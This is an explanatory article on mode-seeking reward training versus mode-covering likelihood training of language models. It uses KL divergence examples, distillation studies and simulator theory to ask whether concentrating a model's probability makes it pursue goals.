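# Mode-seeking reinforcement learning, mode-covering likelihood training, and whether concentration makes a model an agent

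## Two ways to train the same language model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers shape those probabilities in two ways. In likelihood training, they adjust the network to give existing text a high probability. In reward training, also called reinforcement learning, the network generates text, and developers score it and adjust the network so that high-scoring text becomes more probable. Most current chatbots and coding agents have gone through both.

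Machine-learning researchers call likelihood training mode-covering and reward training mode-seeking. A mode is a region of behavior that a distribution makes much more probable than its surroundings. Likelihood training heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something in the data, so the model spreads its probability widely. Reward training scores only what the model itself produces, so probability concentrates on outputs that score well. Mathematically, these are two directions of a single measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

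On the usual account, likelihood training spreads a model's probability out, while reinforcement learning concentrates it. If so, does that concentration make the model pursue goals? Some researchers suspect that it marks the point where a text predictor becomes an agent, but it may mean only that the model's answers have become more alike.

### A distribution over texts

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it by giving every candidate a probability. In its running example, "So long and thanks for", a model with a toy vocabulary of four words might give *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. Real models choose from tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

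Next-token probabilities are enough to fix the probability of any whole text. One multiplies them along the line:

P(w₁, w₂, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

The vertical bar means "given". A special token marks the end of a text, so the formula lets one network define a distribution over texts of every length. An ungrammatical sentence gets a small but nonzero probability, and a common falsehood may get a large one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) says that high probability means "typical, not correct".

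To sample text from a language model, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A trajectory is one whole output, from first token to last.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the draw is. It is calculated in bits as H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the options. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, four equally likely words have two, and a draw whose outcome is certain has zero. The four-word example has about 1.75 bits, a little below the two-bit maximum for four words.

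Whoever runs a model can change that figure without any training, by means of a setting called temperature. The network first computes a raw score for each token and then converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing all the scores by a number below one before the conversion exaggerates the differences between them, and dividing by a number above one flattens them. Jurafsky and Martin work out the probabilities for their example at several temperatures, and the entropies follow from the formula:

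| Temperature | all | the | your | that | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | just under 2 bits |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | about 1.75 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | about 1.35 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | under 0.3 bits |

As the temperature approaches zero, the software in effect always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same text. That text tends to be generic and repetitive. At temperature 1, the software occasionally picks a strange token, because the many improbable tokens have enough probability in total. People commonly use a temperature between the two.

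Small differences in entropy per token become large over a trajectory because the entropies of the steps add up. If every step of a hundred-token answer had the same entropy as the one in the table, the total would be about 175 bits at temperature 1 and fewer than 30 at temperature 0.1. Low entropy means only that the output is predictable, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an entropy of zero.

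### The same network as a policy

Reinforcement learning developed around games and robots and has its own vocabulary. A policy is a rule that maps each situation, or state, to a probability distribution over actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, starts with a thermostat that turns the heater on with probability one when the room is below 70°F and otherwise leaves it off. In the field's usage, the thermostat has a policy and is an "agent", but neither term implies that it has purposes.

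The terms of reinforcement learning apply to a language model without any change to the network. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) shows how they correspond. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and an action is the choice of the next token, which is then added to the text. The reward usually comes once, when a program or another model scores the finished output. Because nothing outside the model intervenes between the first token and the last, one can also treat the entire answer as a single action with one reward. In this view, reward training reshapes the probability distribution over complete texts that likelihood training produced.

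Developers can let certain strings in a language model's output trigger a web search, a calculator or a command on a computer, and feed the result back into the text. Jurafsky and Martin call such a system an agent, and they stress that the underlying operation is still token prediction, with actions added to the list of things the model can generate. But the state now depends partly on the world, because a search may return nothing or a command may fail, and the model generates the next token from text that includes that result.

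"Agent" can mean the learner in a reinforcement-learning problem or a language model with tools. When we ask whether concentration makes a model an agent, we mean a third thing, a system that pursues a goal. Such a system reaches the same end in a different way when circumstances change.

### Four stages of training

Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a modern model into four stages. Developers differ over the details, but the order is fairly standard.

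| Stage | Training signal | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Probability given to the actual next token | A fixed corpus, mostly web pages |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The same, for the response only | A fixed set of instructions with responses |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Score from a model of human preferences | Usually the model itself |
| Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers | Result of an automatic check | The model itself |

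In pretraining, the program goes through the corpus position by position and computes the loss at each one as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With logarithms to base 2, a token with a probability of one half has a loss of one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of about ten bits. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training pushes the model to give some probability to everything the corpus contains. The program then moves to the next position in the real text, regardless of what the model would have generated. Lambert puts the usual scale at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more in *Lecture 1* of the course that accompanies his book.

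The result is a base model, which continues text. Lambert gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a page of such facts might. Tülu 3, which went through the later training stages, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

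Supervised fine-tuning accounts for part of that difference. Developers collect instructions with suitable responses and train the model on them with the same likelihood loss as before, counting only the tokens of the response. Lambert reports that these datasets grew from about ten thousand examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, to about a million for Tülu 3 two years later.

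RLHF uses a different kind of training signal. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Most versions subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which is the language model as it was before this stage. A coefficient called beta sets the strength of the penalty. The smaller beta is, the further the model can move from the reference model to increase its reward.

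The last stage replaces the reward model with a check that a program can run. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) gives the simplest case, a function that returns one if the answer matches the known solution and zero otherwise. The model usually generates reasoning before the answer. This method works well for arithmetic problems and for formal requirements such as a minimum number of sentences or a particular file format. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that many recent recipes for this stage leave out the penalty for drift.

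The right-hand column of the table matters as much as the middle one. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) contrasts the two kinds of training by what developers have to work with. In pretraining, they have plenty of samples from the distribution they want to match, but no formula for the probability of an arbitrary text under it. In reward training, they can score any text, but their only samples come from the model. So even a very good answer earns no reward if the model never generates it.

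The type of training signal does not always determine where the training text comes from. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular substitute for full RLHF, learns from pairs of better and worse responses in a fixed dataset, and the model generates nothing during training. In rejection sampling, the model generates many responses, a scorer picks the best, and ordinary likelihood training follows on those. Developers also alternate between likelihood training and reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, the makers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model of 2025, fine-tuned it on examples of reasoning, ran large-scale reinforcement learning, used the result to build a new fine-tuning set of some 800,000 examples, and finished with more reinforcement learning. "Reward-trained" is convenient shorthand for such a model, but comparisons with its base version are hard to interpret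 because several kinds of training separate the two.

### Three things that "concentrated" can mean

*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) suggests that concentration and agency go together. It proposes a trade-off between world models, which represent the full set of ways a text could continue, and agent models, which act through the text they generate. An agent model may need to give up some of those possibilities to keep a long output on course. Lambert recalls that RLHF had a more modest reputation in 2023, when a common view was that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability, and later training only selects a "subdistribution of formats" for talking to users. *Predicting vs. Acting* also uses the word "subdistribution", but the two views disagree about what the model has narrowed to.

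Part of the trouble is that talk of a narrow or consistent model can refer to any of three properties.

*Variety between samples* is how much repeated outputs for the same prompt differ. Suppose someone asks a model a hundred times to plan a weekend in Lisbon. If all hundred plans name the same hotel and restaurant, variety is low. Entropy over whole trajectories roughly measures this, but it also counts differences in wording between otherwise identical plans.

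*Consistency within a trajectory* is how far the steps of a single output serve the same goal, so it can be judged from one output alone. In a plan for a weekend in Lisbon, the dinner budget should depend on what the hotel cost, and if the cheap hotel is full, the next step should be to search for another cheap one. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an example from ReAct, an early method for giving language models tools. The task is to find out what else, besides the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote was designed for. A search shows that the program is called Front Row. The model looks that up and gets only a list of similar titles, so it searches for "Front Row (software)", finds the page and answers the question. These steps all serve the same goal, and they would still do so if a second run reached the answer by another route. Similarly, a good planner could produce a hundred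 different weekends in Lisbon that all stay within the budget.

*Consistency across contexts* is the degree to which a model pursues the same goal across different prompts and environments. The Lisbon planner keeps to 300 euros because the prompt sets that limit. If the prompt asked for luxury, it might spend freely and plan just as competently. If thrift were the model's own goal, the model would also economize when nobody had asked it to, such as when choosing parts for a bridge or giving advice about a wedding. A hundred identical plans for Lisbon are no evidence of this kind of consistency, which is roughly what people usually have in mind when they worry that training will give a model goals.

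## Forward and reverse KL divergence

Likelihood training and reward training can both be described as moving a model's distribution toward a target distribution. In likelihood training, the target is the distribution the data came from. In reward training, the reward helps define the target. KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the target, and its value depends on which of the two distributions the average is taken over.

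Call the target p and the model q. Forward KL is an average over the target:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here x runs over every possible output, such as every text a language model could write. The ratio p(x)/q(x) compares the two probabilities of the same output. Its logarithm is positive if the model makes the output less probable than the target does, and negative if the model makes it more probable. The weight p(x) means that outputs count in proportion to how often the target produces them. Reverse KL exchanges the two distributions:

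KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

Each output is now weighted by how often the model produces it, and the positive terms come from outputs that the model produces more often than the target does. Both divergences are zero if the model and the target are identical, and positive otherwise. The examples below mostly use natural logarithms, which give values in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Forward and reverse KL differ most when one distribution gives an output zero probability. If the target sometimes produces an output that the model never produces, the ratio p(x)/q(x) has a zero in the denominator, and forward KL is infinite however good the match is elsewhere. Reverse KL gives that output no weight and can stay small. For example, a model that reproduces one of two equal modes perfectly and ignores the other has a reverse KL of one bit. Reverse KL is infinite when the model sometimes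 produces an output that the target never does. Forward KL has no term for that output, and rises only because the model has less probability left for the outputs that do occur.

The labels "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" follow from this. A model must give some probability to every mode of the target to achieve a low forward KL, but it can achieve a fairly low reverse KL by concentrating on a single mode. Aboulalaâ also lists the names "mass-covering", "zero-avoiding" and "inclusive" for the forward direction and "exclusive" for the reverse.

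### A drone and a tree

The standard illustration comes from imitation learning, the branch of robotics in which a machine learns by copying demonstrations. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes an expert who avoids a tree by turning left or right with equal probability. If the learner's steering must follow a single bell curve of fixed width, likelihood training centers the curve between the two routes, and the learner drives into the tree.

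In a three-outcome version that can be worked out by hand, a drone must pass a tree. The target distribution assigns 49% probability to going left, 49% to going right and 2% to hitting the tree. Only two policies are available.

| | Left | Into the tree | Right | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Commit left | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.59 |
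| Spread | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

For "commit left", the forward calculation is

0.49 ln(0.49/0.90) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.08) + 0.49 ln(0.49/0.02) = −0.30 − 0.03 + 1.57 = 1.24

Nearly all of the divergence comes from the route on the right, which the target takes about half the time and the policy almost never takes. "Spread" has no such gap. It hits the tree far too often, but the tree has a weight of only 0.02 in the forward sum. In the reverse sum, the tree has a weight of one third and contributes 0.94, and the other two terms reduce the total by 0.26.

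Minimizing forward KL therefore produces a drone that hits the tree a third of the time, while minimizing reverse KL produces one that commits to going left. The second drone still crashes four times as often as the target, but it looks much more competent than the first.

Ke and colleagues tested a starker case, with an expert who chooses equally between two actions and never takes a third. The learner could take the same one of the expert's actions every time, or it could follow a random policy that sometimes took the third. Forward KL is infinite for the first policy and reverse KL is infinite for the second, so the two objectives select different policies. Ke and colleagues favor reverse KL for such tasks, arguing that a robot needs only one good way around an obstacle. That argument depends on the task, and it would be a poor reason to train a model of everything people write on a single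 kind of text.

### The two directions disagree only when the model misses its target

The drone's developer had to choose between two bad policies. If the target itself had been available, both divergences would have been zero for it, so minimizing either one would have selected it. Many accounts leave this out and conclude from an example like this one that forward KL spreads probability and reverse KL concentrates it.

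Forward and reverse KL can agree on which policy is best even when that policy matches the target only roughly. Suppose we add a third policy that tosses a coin before each flight and then commits to the left or the right, with the same 8% risk of hitting the tree. Its probabilities are 0.46, 0.08 and 0.46. Forward KL falls to 0.03 and reverse KL to 0.05, so the coin-tossing policy wins by a wide margin in both directions. It covers both routes, yet each flight commits to one of them. "Spread" crashed because it also covered the tree, not because it covered both sides, but it was the only earlier policy that covered both.

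*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) already notes that the differences between forward and reverse KL are most visible when a model is too simple for its target, such as a single-peaked model for a target with several peaks. In simulations for *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) first fitted a Gaussian, a bell curve with only a center and a width to adjust. As textbooks describe, the curve avoided regions where the target had little probability under reverse KL, and stretched over everything the target covered under forward KL. When they replaced the Gaussian with a categorical distribution, which has a separately adjustable probability for each option, both directions produced a close copy of the whole target.

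Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, argue that the labels "mode-seeking" and "mode-covering" do not apply to language models, because a model's next-token distribution is categorical. They studied distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the token probabilities of a larger "teacher". The teacher's probabilities are known, so developers can train the student with either divergence. Wu and colleagues prove that if the student's token scores can vary freely, training with either divergence converges only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. In their toy experiments, they trained one student with each divergence, and both matched the teacher after 200 passes through the data.

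How the model is built can reverse the usual prediction. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested which direction makes a model forget more. They represented old knowledge and a new task as two bell curves, trained a model toward the new one, and measured how much of its overlap with the old one it had lost once it had learned the new task well. For a single-peaked model, the loss was 0.64 with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL, as the labels suggest. For a two-peaked model, the loss was 0.12 with forward KL, while reverse KL left the old peak largely intact and moved the other peak to the new task. A mode-seeking objective can therefore preserve more modes than a mode-covering one if the model has a spare peak to move.

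### Can a large language model match its target?

GX-Chen and colleagues count large pretrained models among the flexible distributions. With hundreds of billions of parameters, such a model resembles the categorical simulation more than a bell curve, but it still falls short of its target in several ways.

One limit is in the output layer, which computes a language model's scores for tens of thousands of tokens from an internal vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, so the model cannot represent every possible set of next-token distributions. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that the limit is looser than it appears, because a vector of two numbers is enough, in principle, to give the most probable token its correct probability in any context. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compared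 models with the next-token frequencies in their training text, then calculated how well an output layer of the same width could fit those frequencies if nothing else constrained it. The unconstrained layer could fit the sampled frequencies well, but the trained network fit them less closely, so most of the misfit in that sample came from somewhere other than the output layer.

A more serious limit is that the model must use the same weights for every context. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, studied this with a toy language model in which each context is a fixed random vector and one layer of adjustable weights turns it into next-token probabilities. The number of contexts this layer can fit is proportional to its number of weights. With few contexts, students trained with either divergence ended up with almost the same entropy as the teacher.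 With more contexts, the students' entropies differed, and forward KL left the student with more entropy than the teacher, by an amount exactly equal to the remaining forward KL. The same equality happens to hold for the drone's "spread" policy, whose entropy of 1.10 nats exceeds the target's 0.78 by 0.32, which is also its forward KL.

Even when a model doesn't match its target, reverse KL only tends to be mode-seeking. It usually left the student less random than the teacher, but when there were too many contexts, or the teacher spread its probability over too many tokens, it made the student more random as well. A similar reversal occurs in the drone example if the target hits the tree 5% of the time instead of 2%, with the rest split evenly between the two sides. Reverse KL would then be 0.55 for "commit left" and 0.40 for "spread", so "spread" would have the lower KL in both directions.

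### How large the misfit is

One can estimate a pretrained model's misfit from its training loss. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) explains that the average loss equals the entropy of the text plus the forward KL from the text to the model. Nobody knows the entropy of text exactly, but researchers can estimate it by extrapolating from the losses of successive models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses this method to estimate an entropy of about 0.593 bits per byte for contexts of 512 bytes. The best open model it measured, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of about 0.638, so its forward KL was roughly 0.044 bits per byte.

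That is only about 7% of the loss, and the floor is uncertain. But divergence adds up along a text, as entropy does. At that rate, a passage of a thousand bytes, about 170 English words, has a forward KL of 44 bits. Typical human passages of that length would be about 20 trillion times less probable under the model than under the true distribution. So a model can be close to the true distribution on each token and still be far from it over whole trajectories.

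The misfit is also in the direction that theory predicts. Because forward KL adds exactly the remaining divergence to a model's entropy, the entropy should equal the loss at the end of likelihood training. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They found that the two were nearly equal after pretraining and after supervised fine-tuning, on the data each model was last trained on. They conclude that pretrained models err by assigning probability to text outside the data's range, rather than by being overconfident about the most likely tokens. This is the same kind of error that "spread" makes, but far smaller at each step.

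### What happens when real networks train in both directions

The choice of divergence affects the result in distillation experiments, which it would not do if large networks could match their targets in practice. Zucchet and Linderman trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with teachers of several sizes. They varied the divergence and, separately, whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. In every combination, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. The source of the text had an effect two to three times smaller.

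In *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, Luong, Tran and Chen (2026) reply to Wu and colleagues that the proof assumes a student with enough capacity and training that runs to the exact optimum, both of which are rare in practice. Their students had an average confidence of 0.91 with reverse KL and 0.75 with forward KL, and scored 0.600 and 0.755 respectively on a measure of variety in word pairs. A different measure of variety barely changed, so the size of the drop in variety depends on the measure used. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a student with less than a third of its teacher's parameters reached a loss of 2.42 on real text with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. That comparison favored forward KL, since loss on real text is itself a forward measure, but two students that had both matched the teacher would have had the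 same loss.

There is also some anecdotal evidence from pretraining. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* describes some early pretraining experiments in which its author and a colleague minimized reverse KL by mistake. The models soon began to produce much more similar texts, and their reverse KL improved while their forward KL got worse.

Part of the reason is that training stops early. In Wu and colleagues' demonstrations, the two directions took more than 50 passes through the data to converge, and they note that actual distillation runs use 10 or 20. Reverse KL is also slow to restore a mode that the model has already lost, because its gradient for an option's score is multiplied by the model's own probability for that option. The forward KL gradient is simply the difference between the model's probability and the target's. Suppose the drone can adjust all three probabilities freely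 but starts out going right only once in 10,000 flights. Forward KL then pushes the score for "right" upward about 500 times as hard as reverse KL does. Both would eventually reach the target, but a reverse KL run of ordinary length might end with a drone that still almost always goes left.

Calling reward training "mode-seeking" is therefore not enough to explain why a model is narrow. The model may have lacked the capacity to match its target, training may have ended too soon, or the model may have closely matched a target that was already narrow.

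## What likelihood training covers: many writers with many aims

Pretraining minimizes forward KL, although the program that runs it computes only the loss at each token. Adding up the losses along a text x gives −log q(x). The average of this quantity over texts from the distribution p is the cross-entropy, which splits into the entropy of the text and forward KL:

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

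The model cannot change the entropy, so any reduction in the loss reduces forward KL by the same amount. In practice, the loss is averaged over a finite corpus. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) note in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that the model approaches human writing only if the corpus represents that writing well.

The x in these sums is a whole text, or as much of one as fits in the model's context. A model could match the frequency of every sentence in the corpus and still have a large divergence, because the end of a text has to fit its beginning. Usually the two fit because one person wrote both. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes web text as mostly written by people who each had a particular goal in writing. A writer with beliefs and desires forms an intention and produces text, but the corpus records only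 the text. Software generated some of the corpus, but likelihood training mostly covers what people write when they are trying to achieve something.

### Two kinds of writer in one model

Suppose half the writers in a corpus pursue aim A and half pursue aim B. Every text has ten steps, each either *a* or *b*. At each step, an A-writer chooses *a* with probability 0.9, and a B-writer chooses it with probability 0.1. No text is labeled with its writer's aim.

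A model that matches this corpus gives *a* a probability of 0.5 at the first step. If the first step is *a*, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the writer is an A-writer:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Each further *a*-step multiplies the odds by nine, and each *b*-step divides them by nine.

| Text so far | Probability of an A-writer | Probability that the next step is *a* |
|---|---|---|
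| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *a* | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| *a a* | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| *a a a* | 0.999 | 0.90 |

The same arithmetic applies when the model generates a text, even though there is no writer to identify. The model draws its first step at random, and that step then counts as evidence about the rest. Within a few steps, the text almost always settles into the pattern of one kind of writer. The results have the same distribution as if a coin toss had picked a writer who then produced all ten steps. Over many samples, half the texts are directed toward A and half toward B.

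The loss penalizes two other models. One chooses each step by tossing a fair coin, which gives the right overall share of *a*-steps. The other imitates only A-writers.

| Model | Texts with at least eight steps of one kind | Loss per text | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers both kinds of writer | 93% | 5.7 bits | 0 |
| Tosses a coin at every step | 11% | 10.0 bits | 4.3 bits |
| Imitates A-writers only | 93% | 17.4 bits | 11.7 bits |

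The A-only model has the highest loss because it makes the B-writers' texts extremely improbable. The coin-tossing model also has a high loss, because its texts are less consistent than the writers'. Coverage therefore limits consistency between samples, but not within a trajectory. If the writers stick to their aims, likelihood training pushes the model to produce texts with consistent aims.

The example also shows that we can learn little about aims from entropy. Of the 5.7 bits in the first row, only about one comes from the choice between A and B, and the rest come from the writers' occasional lapses. Fixing the model on a single aim would remove that one bit, however long the texts were.

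Andreas ran a similar experiment with a small neural network. He generated 10,000 documents of ten statements each, from three equally common types of author. The first type believed one set of propositions, the second believed another, and the third believed both, even where they conflicted. The training data did not label the authors. When Andreas sampled from the trained network, 31% of the documents were consistent with the first type, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state halfway through a document with 98% accuracy. Setting that state to the average for the first type made the network produce that type's statements 89% of the time. Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is clearly not an agent with something to communicate, since it contradicts itself from one sample to the next,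 but that it can imitate authors who are.

Large models do this less neatly. Andreas gives the example of a version of GPT-3 that was given a sentence about the narrator never having eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and continued it by saying that she always used to make it. But the pattern holds well enough to matter in practice. Kang and colleagues use pretrained models to simulate people in conversation, and find that the models assign real human replies about the same average probability as their own. They warn that two runs from the same short description of a person will often disagree about everything the description leaves out. They do not count this as an error, because many different people fit the description and each run picks out a different group of them.

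### Twenty questions

If a model settles on a writer only through the text it produces, it should not be committed to anything it has not written. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) illustrate this in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. A person would choose an object and answer accordingly, but the chatbot does not choose one, and its answers are at best consistent with one another. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits those answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

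Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues ran a controlled test of this in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026). A model hosted a game of hangman, and after four turns the researchers split the conversation into several copies. In one copy, they asked for the secret word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the game so far. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. Four models with no private notes passed in 2% to 12% of games. When the same models could keep their hidden reasoning from turn to turn, they passed in 82% to 98%. Shanahan and colleagues had predicted this remedy in a footnote. The remedy was less reliable in a second game, in which the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness. One model passed only 16% of the time in that game, even when it kept its reasoning.

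These chat models had training beyond likelihood training, but the limit comes from the way people use them. In an ordinary chat, the model's next reply depends only on its fixed weights, the text so far and chance. Baldelli and colleagues prove that such a system cannot hold a secret fixed while the text is still consistent with more than one secret.

The system need not contradict itself. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) study a game in which the host thinks of a five-digit number and scores each guess at it. They simulated a host that had no number. For each guess, this host randomly picked a number compatible with its earlier scores and answered as if that were the secret. Games against it took 5.92 guesses on average, the same as games against a host with a real secret. In theory, the two hosts' answers are indistinguishable, for the same reason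 that the mixture model is indistinguishable from a randomly chosen writer.

Real systems fall short of that ideal. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026, and it contradicted itself in all five, between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when they guessed that number, it replied that only two digits were right. Five games are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a host that reliably kept track of its own answers would not have failed every time.

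Huang, Sun and colleagues report a similar problem in older models in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025). In a long version of twenty questions, GPT-4o answered 250 questions without contradicting itself in 13.5% of trials. They attribute the failures to the model not having stored an object. But when they told the model its object at every step and supplied the correct rankings of objects by size, weight and so on, it succeeded in only 27.5% of trials. Most of the failures must therefore have had some other cause, such as mistakes in comparing objects.

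Another of their tests shows how concentration can look like commitment. Huang and colleagues asked models to think of a number from one to ten, then asked about each number in a separate conversation. When asked about seven, one version of GPT-4o said yes 60% of the time, and almost 90% at a low temperature. A model that always said seven would pass the regeneration test without having chosen a number beforehand.

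### Simulators and hidden sources

Shanahan and colleagues generalize from the game to a picture of pretrained models, much of which they credit to janus, a pseudonymous writer on AI. In this picture, the model is a simulator, and the characters in its text are simulacra. A simulacrum can pursue a goal skillfully, but the simulator has no goals, just as the laws of physics govern both a fox and the rabbit it is chasing without favoring either. At any point in a text, many characters still fit what has been written, and each new sentence rules some out.

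janus supports the claim about goals with an argument from the way pretraining works. If a model wanted to predict text accurately, it would have a reason to make text more predictable, for example by steering conversations toward simple topics. But pretraining gives it no chance to learn this, because the model's predictions never affect which text comes next. Better prediction also doesn't require the characters to become better at reaching their goals. A model that predicts a poor chess player well will play poor chess.

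Critics reply that the simulator picture is no more accurate than saying that the model predicts the next token, and is useful mainly as a shorthand. Another objection is that the difference between a model and its characters may not matter much in practice. A character with access to email can send a message whether or not anything behind the character wants to send it. Shanahan and colleagues accept this point but hold that the simulator itself has no agency, "not even in a degraded sense".

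The most important limit of janus's argument is that it covers only pretraining. In reward training, the model's own output affects what happens next and how it is scored. Given the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game, a chess program that learned by trying to win will play the moves it rates highest rather than imitate Carlsen. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a version of the simulator view for current chatbots, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper leaves open whether a model might have sources of agency outside that character.

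A more mathematical version of the idea explains how models learn from examples in a prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 makes "Polish" the most probable continuation, although nobody trained it on that task. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suggest that the model is inferring a hidden source, which they call a concept. In this case the concept is a kind of text, the short biography. The prediction is an average over concepts:

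p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

This is the calculation from the mixture example, with concepts in place of writers. Real biographies seldom jump from one person's nationality to another's name, so the prompt is unlikely under every concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the model can still identify the right concept if each example provides more information about the concept than the odd format obscures. The weight of every wrong concept then shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, just as the odds of a B-writer fall by a factor of nine with each *a*-step.

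The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly, that the right concept is among those it has learned, and that each concept generates text by a simple process called a hidden Markov model. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), later researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, larger networks also learned better from examples than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which a theory about the training distribution alone cannot explain. Where the theory holds, it explains how a model infers what kind of text it is continuing, without requiring the model to have an aim of its own.

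### When a model takes its own output as evidence

In the mixture example, the model can treat its own first step as evidence without harm, because the only unknown is which aim the text will pursue, and the text itself settles that. Problems arise when the writers' choices depended on facts about the world that the model cannot observe.

Suppose the writers are assistants whose clients told them whether to aim for A or B, and the corpus omits these instructions. A model trained on the assistants' work serves a new client without being told which aim the client wants. It takes an *a*-step by chance. In the corpus, an *a*-step was good evidence that the client wanted A, so the model's probability for A rises to 0.9, and after three *a*-steps it is 0.999. But the model has learned nothing about this client, and the correct probability is still 0.5. Its work will be as consistent as any assistant's,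 but it will pursue the wrong aim half the time.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). In their simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on the expert's record learns that the opened box always contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random, it predicts a prize with certainty, though the true chance is one half.

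In theory, the remedy is to treat the model's own actions differently from its observations. If θ is the hidden fact and *a* is the action, ordinary conditioning multiplies the prior probability of θ by P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have taken that action. If the model chose the action without knowing θ, that factor should be left out, so that only the action's results count as evidence. Statisticians call this intervening on *a* and write it as do(a), with P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ).

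Ortega and colleagues show the difference between conditioning and intervention with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. They ran an imitator of this expert six times for twenty rounds each, three times with conditioning and three times with intervention. With conditioning, the imitator settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of these, it played the same bad machine 19 times out of 20 and won five times. With intervention, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs.

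The conditioning imitator gets stuck because playing a machine and losing raises the odds it assigns to that machine being the best. Playing the machine multiplies those odds, relative to any other machine, by 0.6/0.1, or six. Losing multiplies them by 0.25/0.75, or one third, so each losing play doubles the odds. The imitator's behavior is highly consistent but insensitive to failure, which is the opposite of changing means to reach an end.

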